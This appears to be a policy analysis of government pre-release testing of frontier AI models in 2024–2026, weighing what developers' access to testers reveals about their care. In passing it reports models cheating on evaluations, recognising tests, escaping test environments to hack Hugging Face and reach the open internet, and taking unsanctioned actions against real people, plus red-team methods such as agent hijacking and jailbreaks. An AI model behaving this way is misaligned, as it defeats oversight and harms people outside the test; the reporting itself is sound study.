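The process also gives the government wide discretion. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the National Security Agency both sets and applies the threshold for a covered model, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to guess how officials will use their discretion, and may cooperate partly to stay on good terms with them.

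### Why compelled access can't reveal type

Access was formally voluntary throughout, but how voluntary it was in practice depended on the date and the model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when no one had publicly threatened an American developer that declined. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, when officials were probably already drafting the order, so these companies may have expected more pressure.

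By July the makers of the most capable models had much less freedom. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cybersecurity models. A White House official denied that the government gave "approvals for AI releases" and insisted that taking part was voluntary. But Anthropic had just spent almost three weeks unable to sell its best models, which made even a polite request from the same government hard to treat as optional.

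A severe enough threat produces pooling by itself because every type of developer grants access, so observers can learn about the threat from that access but not about a developer's type. When pressure brings in only some of the reluctant developers, observers can still learn something about type from access, but less than they could without the pressure.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would grant access without pressure, and that observers initially see a 50% chance that any given developer is careful. Pressure then leads the same share of the remaining developers of each type to grant access.

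| Share of reluctant developers brought in by pressure | Careful developers granting access | Careless developers granting access | Likelihood ratio | Belief that one granting access is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Nine-tenths | 96% | 92% | 1.04 | 51% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Without pressure, 40% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones refuse. If pressure leads half of the refusers in each group to agree, the figures drop to 20% and 40%, and careful developers are still half as likely as careless ones to refuse. In this example, pressure makes refusals rarer but does not make a refusal stronger evidence of carelessness. An observer who believes that pressure on developers has grown should therefore treat a new agreement as weaker evidence of care, but has no reason to judge a refusal more harshly than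 before.

Observers usually don't know how much pressure a developer was under, because officials apply much of it in private. The request to Meta was confidential until someone leaked it. The first row is probably the closest match for the agreements of August 2024, and one of the last two rows is probably the closest for access to a model of Fable 5's class after June 2026.

### Legal duties to test

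A clear legal duty to submit models for testing would remove what choice developers still have. The United States has no such federal duty, and when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the law in July 2026, mandatory testing before release existed only in proposed legislation.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, concentrates on what companies publish. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must also report incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require outside testing, but these developers must disclose, for each new model, how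 far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise relies mainly on written safety plans and incident reports.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attacks and monitor serious incidents (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024). A company can do all of this with its own staff. The act's code of practice, published in July 2025, also commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI (2025) announced that it had signed.

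None of these laws requires a developer to give an unreleased model to the UK institute or the US centre. A company that has signed the European code can meet its commitment by using private evaluators. The White House accord of September 2026 also involves outside auditors, but Trump called it only "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

A duty to disclose helps outsiders tell developers apart more than a duty to test does, because companies can still refuse outside testing but the refusal becomes visible. California's rule achieves this only in part, because "third-party evaluators" could mean a government institute testing a model with its safeguards off or a consultancy with a week of ordinary access. Compulsory testing is better for finding dangerous flaws, since it also covers developers that would have refused.

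### Goodwill and self-interest

Two government officials gave the New York Times a simpler account of why companies took part. In the reporters' paraphrase, companies had been submitting models for several months "as a goodwill gesture", so that defence and intelligence officials could check for national security risks. This is weak evidence of motive, because it comes from the government that received the models, and officials who wanted the programme to look voluntary had reason to describe it that way. Even if companies did mean it as goodwill, they may also have hoped that officials would remember it.

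OpenAI's proposals show that it saw commercial value in taking part, but not that it joined for that reason. It signed with the US centre in August 2024, seven months before it asked the White House for relief from state laws. It may have hoped for a benefit like this from the start, or it may have joined to find flaws in its models and later noticed that the agreement was useful in lobbying. Even a careful company could dislike hundreds of inconsistent state bills.

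OpenAI's later conduct is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, a year after asking California to accept a federal agreement in place of the state's own rules, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen those rules by adding a duty to monitor models during development and tightening cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, it had learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules would burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead. He also thought such safeguards might well be necessary.

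A developer's motives would be easier to judge if safety and self-interest conflicted, as they would if it kept giving the government access after doing so had plainly hurt it. Anthropic comes closest to this case, because it continued to work with the government on pre-release testing after the ban on its models ended. But by then it knew how quickly the government could shut those models down, so a careless company in its position would probably have done the same.

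OpenAI published its terms in March 2025, while Fortune noted at the time that Meta had not publicised any proposals to the White House. OpenAI can therefore look more calculating than Meta partly because it was more open about what it wanted.

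## How deep the tests went, as developers and testers report it

Once every developer takes part in government testing, a careful one could still set itself apart by giving testers deeper access than its rivals do. Outsiders can use that difference only if they can see it, and for that they depend mostly on system cards (the safety reports that developers issue with new models) and on whatever the testers publish.

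### What outsiders can compare

An outsider comparing two tests would want to know who did the testing, how long they had, whether they received a model with its safeguards turned off, whether they could read the model's reasoning, and who controlled publication. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is what a model writes out before it answers. Testers who read it sometimes find that a model has recognised that it is being tested or is planning to cheat.

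The table covers some of the better-documented cases. The 2025 details come from *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Whittaker. The 2026 details come from two publications by the non-profit evaluator METR, one on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*; from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*; and from *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) works through Anthropic's system card. A blank cell means that these sources don't settle the point, though the developer may have done so elsewhere.

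| Model | Outside tester | Safeguards-off version | Reasoning open to testers | Who reported the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025) | UK institute | Yes | The safety monitor's | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025) | US centre | | | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025) | UK institute and US centre | | | Anthropic |
| Best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (early 2026) | METR | | The models' own | METR |
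| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | Apollo Research | | | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June 2026) | METR | Yes | The model's own | METR, after OpenAI's approval |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | UK institute and METR | | | Anthropic |

The length of access is the hardest detail to find. METR listed what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol but not how many days of access it had. Without that number, an outsider can't tell a light test from an elevated one, because the UK institute's tiers differ mainly in how much time staff spend.

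METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is otherwise unusually detailed. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and told METR about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of that review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

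Even with good access, METR got no estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that it considered robust. The time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

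### Attacks on OpenAI's systems in 2025

ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user on websites and in other software. The British and American testers attacked it in different ways, according to Whittaker's summary of the companies' announcements of 6 October 2025.

The US centre looked for ways to take over the agent and found two new flaws. Under certain conditions, these let an attacker remotely control the systems the agent was using in the session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

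The UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions with the safeguards off ("helpful-only") and access to the reasoning of the safety monitor, an automated check for dangerous content. With that reasoning, testers could see why the monitor blocked an attack, reword the attack and try again, whereas a criminal would have to guess. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters.

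The one-day repair is the most striking detail, but it is probably weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful than its sharing of the monitor's reasoning with the testers. Almost any company would quickly fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. A developer that mainly wanted a favorable report could have withheld the monitor's reasoning.

Anthropic let both bodies attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter its models' inputs and outputs. Their findings included universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests at once, and Anthropic changed the filters' design. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the oldest American agreements, thus also described deep tests in 2025. A standing relationship with testers makes deep access easier to arrange, so an observer who already thinks better of the two for signing early should give them less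 than full additional credit for the deep tests.

The developers also chose what to announce. If a company fixes half the flaws that testers find and describes only those, it will appear to the public to have fixed them all.

### A 32-step attack, and Muse Spark

In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and a single mistake ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right about 96% of the time to succeed that often. With only ten attempts, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

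This finding is about the model's ability. Outsiders can learn little from it about how careful Anthropic is, except that Anthropic was dealing with a tester that would publish an alarming result in its own name.

Meta's report on Muse Spark, from the same month, runs to more than 150 pages. Its abstract credits Apollo Research, a private evaluator, as the independent tester. Apollo found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. A team of outside human attackers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta patched before launch.

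Meta published several comparisons in which its model, Muse Spark, did worse than competitors' models. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation got past Muse Spark's safeguards 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks, Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests and Opus 4.6 with about 8%. Meta also judged that without safeguards Muse Spark would pose a "high risk" of chemical or biological misuse.

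Meta was slow to sign with the US centre, but it had been willing to let other outsiders examine its models. Weeks before the launch, it had joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in giving METR its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, for a review of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Meta's objection to signing, if it had one, may have been to the government or to particular terms. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be for a company that refused all outside examination.

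### What depth can reflect besides care

Muse Spark was also much less capable than Mythos Preview at the kind of task in the 32-step attack. In Meta's own tests, it completed none of ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyber operations, while OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 solved five of eleven in an earlier version. A government tester would have had much less reason to spend weeks attacking Muse Spark, even if Meta had offered the same access as Anthropic.

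In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute concentrated on systems that were likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It also aimed to put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities where it saw more risk. The depth of a test therefore partly reflects how dangerous the model might be. Comparing developers whose models are about equally capable removes some of this effect, but leaves few developers to compare.

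The testers' capacity also limits how deep the tests go. Expert red-teaming takes so much work that the institute usually tried each scenario only once. The US centre has about an eighth of the British budget and agreements with more American developers, so a company tested mainly in the United States may get a shallower test whatever it offers.

How much a developer discloses about its tests is separate from how deep they went. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, remarked that an Anthropic system card contains many things that an OpenAI one lacks. But OpenAI can be informative when asked. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates, and that it had worked with the British and American institutes, among others. Ranking developers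 by the detail in their system cards would therefore partly rank their candour. Careful companies may well be more candid, but a company can also publish at length for the publicity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust among the purposes of outside assessment.

Careful and careless developers may also be acting alike in giving testers access to models with safeguards off. In May 2026 NIST said that developers "frequently" supplied the US centre with such models. In an earlier illustration, 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones were assumed to do so on time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.67. If those shares have since risen to 95% and 85%, the ratio is only 1.12. Learning that a developer supplied such a model on time would then raise confidence that it is careful from 50% to 53%, while learning that it didn't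 would lower confidence to 25%. "Frequently" implies that there were exceptions, but the public doesn't know which developers they involved.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the leading developers began to promise deeper scrutiny by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, read internal records and talk to staff.

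Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside testers have usually examined the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. But a model can do damage months earlier, while it is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the finished model can't reveal those. Apollo Research had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but METR had similarly written in June that checking for hidden misbehaviour needs "deep access to internal systems".

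This access should hurt a careless developer considerably more than a careful one. A developer needs little more than a good final model to pass a week of tests, but an evaluator with an employee's access can see which warnings managers ignored. Embedded evaluation therefore has the main property needed in a signal that separates careful developers from careless ones.

Anthropic made the first pledge and, in October, began giving six METR staff "employee-like access", as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) puts it. The six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many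 of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details those of its own agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
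| Other limits on publication | | What staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. METR's first assignment there covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work.

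NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The restriction on internal-only models is serious because embedded evaluators are needed mainly for risks that arise before release.

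Other terms favour the assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can likewise explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. These rights could reveal a lot about OpenAI, because declined requests are direct evidence of what a company doesn't want outsiders to see.

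Anthropic's terms gave readers less than they seemed to promise. Coverage such as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company could not veto METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, a reason that is respectable on safety grounds and also commercially convenient. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR could tell them where the gaps were.

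Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Its choice of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator is harder to reconcile with that standard. Accenture's business includes helping companies deploy AI, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what embedded evaluators should be able to see and report.

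Anthropic made its pledge in September, and Altman responded with his own on the 12th, less than a fortnight later. Working arrangements took longer, but OpenAI's agreements came only 32 days after Anthropic's announcement about METR, so having embedded evaluators set Anthropic apart for about a month. By comparison, Google, Microsoft and xAI took 20 months to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in signing with the US centre.

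Part of the reason may be that both companies had more to gain after the summer's hacking incidents at each of them and the White House accord that followed. In the accord, developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord. Anthropic made its pledge before the accord, so the pledge is somewhat better evidence of care, but Anthropic also had a reputation to repair.

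The two companies' arrangements now share a label, but their terms still differ. This difference is easier to interpret than most differences in depth, because METR works at both companies and both make highly capable models. Neither the testers' ability nor the models' capability can easily explain why METR got broad access at one and a single training run at the other. OpenAI may have been slower for a defensible reason, such as wanting to try out its security arrangements on a small scale. It intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, which would shrink the difference. If the pilot ends without a successor, outsiders will have learned something about OpenAI that they couldn't tell from its original promise.

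For now, the comparison modestly favours Anthropic, but it covers only private evaluators' access. The public knows less about the access either company gives governments.

### Silence at the US centre

Outsiders would depend less on developers' accounts if the US government published its own. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, administration officials told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put President Trump's order of 2 June into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised its story. The centre had not resumed publication by early November.

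Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within the month. In a letter his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help researchers and businesses, and cited the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre had published little about individual tests of American models, so outsiders mainly lost the prospect of a government record against which to check developers' claims when publication paused.

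This may last, because the order of 2 June lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret, but a developer may then have no government result it is free to publish. Its silence therefore doesn't necessarily mean it had a bad result.

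The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported that some critics worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

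Even a risk of political interference makes the centre's statements less informative. Suppose an independent centre would praise 80% of developers that cooperated fully and 30% of the rest. Its praise would raise an observer's confidence that a developer had cooperated fully from 50% to 73%. If politics decided half of its statements, and 60% of those were favourable whatever the developer had done, the same praise would raise that confidence only to 61%. The observer would also have to guess how many statements were political. That problem affects praise the centre has already given, such as its verdict on Anthropic's repaired safeguards in June.

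The UK institute still publishes some results in its own name, so outsiders have a second government source for the developers it tests. xAI has no known British agreement, which leaves the US centre as its only known government tester. Because the centre does not publish its results, the public knows almost nothing about xAI's testing except that the company signed an agreement with the centre.

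## Cases of late, partial or withheld access

A developer that has agreed to government testing still decides whether to give testers each new model in time. It may skip a test because the launch is urgent or because it expects bad results, and a careless developer is more tempted to do so for either reason. A consistent record of access could therefore distinguish careful developers from careless ones even when nearly all of them take part.

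Suppose that a careful developer gives a government each new model in time with a probability of 95%, and a careless one with a probability of 75%, and that each decision is independent. An observer starts at 50% and then learns what happened with eight models. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Record | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the developer is careful |
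|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in time | 66% | 10% | 6.6 | 87% |
| One missed, no explanation | 28% | 27% | 1.05 | 51% |
| Two missed, no explanation | 5% | 31% | 0.17 | 14% |
| Seven in time, one withheld because a government asked | 70% | 13% | 5.2 | 84% |

One unexplained miss cancels almost all the credit for the other seven models. If a government asked for the model to be withheld, and both types would have obeyed, the observer can count only the other seven, as in the last row. Standing agreements make real records less informative than these numbers suggest.

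### Spring 2024

In an April 2024 story based on accounts from four people close to the matter, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that the UK institute had not tested. Anthropic had also released its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test, according to the story.

Two of the three companies gave explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working out with the institute how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

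Clark's explanation fits what happened next. The institute was six months old, and by June it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The explanation accounts less convincingly for why testing was impossible in March, since Google had apparently managed to have Gemini Ultra tested a month earlier.

Clegg had a reasonable point about duplication, and the Bletchley paper partly supported him by giving each government responsibility for its own developers. But the British and American institutes had already begun to address this. The UK institute's blog lists an agreement between them, dated 2 April 2024, to test models jointly and share access to them. They did so before the end of the year with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

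His explanation also implied that Meta would be quick to work with the Americans, but by June 2026 Meta had still not signed an agreement with the US centre. The centre had changed its name, leadership and purpose in the meantime, and Meta may have cooperated with it informally. Even so, Meta's explanation fits the later record much less well than the other one.

When the story appeared, three of the four leading developers had not yet given access, so the lack of access was weak evidence about any one of them. If 70% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones had not yet given access, the likelihood ratio was 0.88, and learning that a developer had not done so would lower confidence that it was careful from 50% to 47%. The following months were more informative, because Anthropic and OpenAI soon gave the institute access and Meta is not known to have done so.

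### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called the release "experimental". Within days it opened the model to all users of the free version of Gemini. The first model card, a short document on how the model works and how Google tested it, came out 22 days after the release and covered safety only briefly. A fuller version followed on 28 April and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

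On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. They complained that Google had published its safety results late and had not disclosed whether government testers were involved. They also argued that calling a publicly available model experimental does not excuse a company from its obligations.

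Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5. But it acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, and it gave no exact date.

The parliamentarians had a better case on disclosure than on access. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain governments' part in testing, and Google had not done so for five months. The text does not require pre-release access, so the late access did not break any written promise.

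Google's defence of the timing depends on the release being "experimental". In April 2025, its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that such releases were meant to gather feedback, and that the safety report would come with the full launch. Google declared the model generally available in June. If that counts as the deployment date, the institute may well have had the model beforehand. But the risk of misuse doesn't depend on what the company calls the release, and by June the public had been using the model for more than two months.

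A careful company might have made the same decision, particularly if it thought its own tests were sufficient. Google also had no published agreement with the institute until December 2025, so nobody may have been responsible for getting models to it on time. Google was under commercial pressure too, but so is every developer, and outsiders most want to know how developers behave under it.

Of the four cases, this one counts most clearly against the developer. No government is known to have asked Google to hold the model back. The institute had been testing unreleased models for over a year, and Google knew how to work with it. Using the figures in the table, a single unexplained miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 (5% against 25%) and would lower confidence from 50% to 17%. The experimental label partly explains the miss, so a ratio nearer 0.4 seems fairer and would lower confidence to 29%.

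Google appears to have given the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment. A question put to the British government in January 2026 presupposed this access. One late model followed by one on time is a better record than the August letter alone would suggest. Criticism from 60 parliamentarians may have contributed to the change.

### xAI

There is no public evidence that any government tested xAI's 2025 models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, before release. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card in August. It had no announced agreement with either government at the time, although it had made the Seoul commitments.

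xAI's agreement with the US centre in May 2026 came a day after reports that the administration was considering executive action on AI, including pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios. Google and Microsoft signed at the same time, so the date doesn't distinguish xAI from them. Whether the centre tested any particular xAI model in 2026, before or after the signature, is not public.

Google confirmed that access to its models came late, but there are no public announcements about access to xAI's. This could mean that no government had xAI's models or that nobody mentioned it. A developer may also prefer to keep its testers anonymous. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey let companies answer that they had commissioned outside tests but preferred not to identify the testers.

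### What the British government would not say

On 2 January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the UK institute had received pre-deployment access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta "equivalent" to the access Google gave for Gemini 3 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An outsider would need almost exactly this comparison to judge whether access was consistent across developers.

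Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". He cited commercial and security sensitivities and added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

The question concerned models that were already public, so secrecy was harder to defend than before a launch, when confirming a test would reveal a company's plans. Perhaps some developers gave access on condition that nobody mentioned it, or the government feared that naming developers that hadn't given access would make them less cooperative. Secrecy for either reason would protect the institute's access to models but limit what outsiders can learn from the institute.

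If half of all tests become public, then using the table's figures, an observer would hear nothing about 52.5% of models from careful developers and 62.5% of models from careless ones. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore 0.84, which lowers confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to only 46%. A confirmed miss would lower it to 17%. So xAI's silence about its 2025 models is a weak reason to think it careless. xAI could improve matters by publishing a list of its models and who tested them, but its not having done so is also weak evidence, because its rivals haven't published complete lists either.

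### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute could not test the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the story and reactions to it.

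The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower claim that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. Neither claim fits the earlier record, since Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3. There is no public list of tests, so even specialist reporters can lose track of earlier cases.

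The loss to the institute was partial. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day, and Mowshowitz notes that the Fable and Mythos versions in each generation are the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos in biology and cybersecurity. British testers could presumably examine Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but they missed the chance to find problems before release and to see how the model behaves when its safeguards don't interfere.

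Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on expanding access to partners at home and abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic, telling ITPro that the institute still worked closely with the company. The spokesperson also volunteered that "only last week" the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Eight months earlier, Narayan had refused to comment on individual models. Ministers and officials have an obvious reason to mention access when it reflects well on the institute and to keep quiet when it doesn't, so the public record makes access look more consistent than it is.

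### The request from Washington

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

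The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why, the senior official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's system cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on the UK institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily its reasoning can be monitored. The system card for GPT-5.6, from that summer, has similar sections. So the UK institute was getting new OpenAI models before release while the policy was supposedly in force.

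The official may have meant that the Americans test models first and the British second. If the US government had finished testing GPT-6 Astra by the end of August but not Mythos 5.1, both developers could have followed the same rule and ended up in different positions. Or the policy may have been new, and the official made it sound older. Or perhaps OpenAI had already shared its model when the request arrived. The dates of the American reviews would settle which explanation is right, but no one has published them.

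*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House's instruction in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so unless the instruction arrived that day, or earlier than Butcher's account implies, Anthropic made its decision without it.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the US government was involved from the start:

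- The administration reportedly already had a say in who could join Glasswing, through a scheme that The Next Web called the Gold Eagle programme.
- Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which is what a company following a US-first rule would do.
- The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also without Mythos 5.1. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

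ENISA's exclusion counts against another explanation, that Anthropic had fallen out with the UK institute. The two did have some cause for friction. On 4 August, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its standard practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

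After that, a careful developer could reasonably have hesitated to hand over a stronger model until the institute had made its test environment safer, but a careless one might also have hesitated because it resented the publicity. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has given the incident as a reason, and they cooperated closely enough to publish parallel analyses of it on 23 October. Anthropic was also poorly placed to criticize the institute's containment, because in September it disclosed four cases of its own in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

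### After the reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. Developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without falling out with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, and said the institute would again see models from developers including Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

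| Model | Release in 2026 | Pre-release access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not, but unconfirmed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Apparently, since its system card includes UK results |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes, with cyber tests on 10–13 November |

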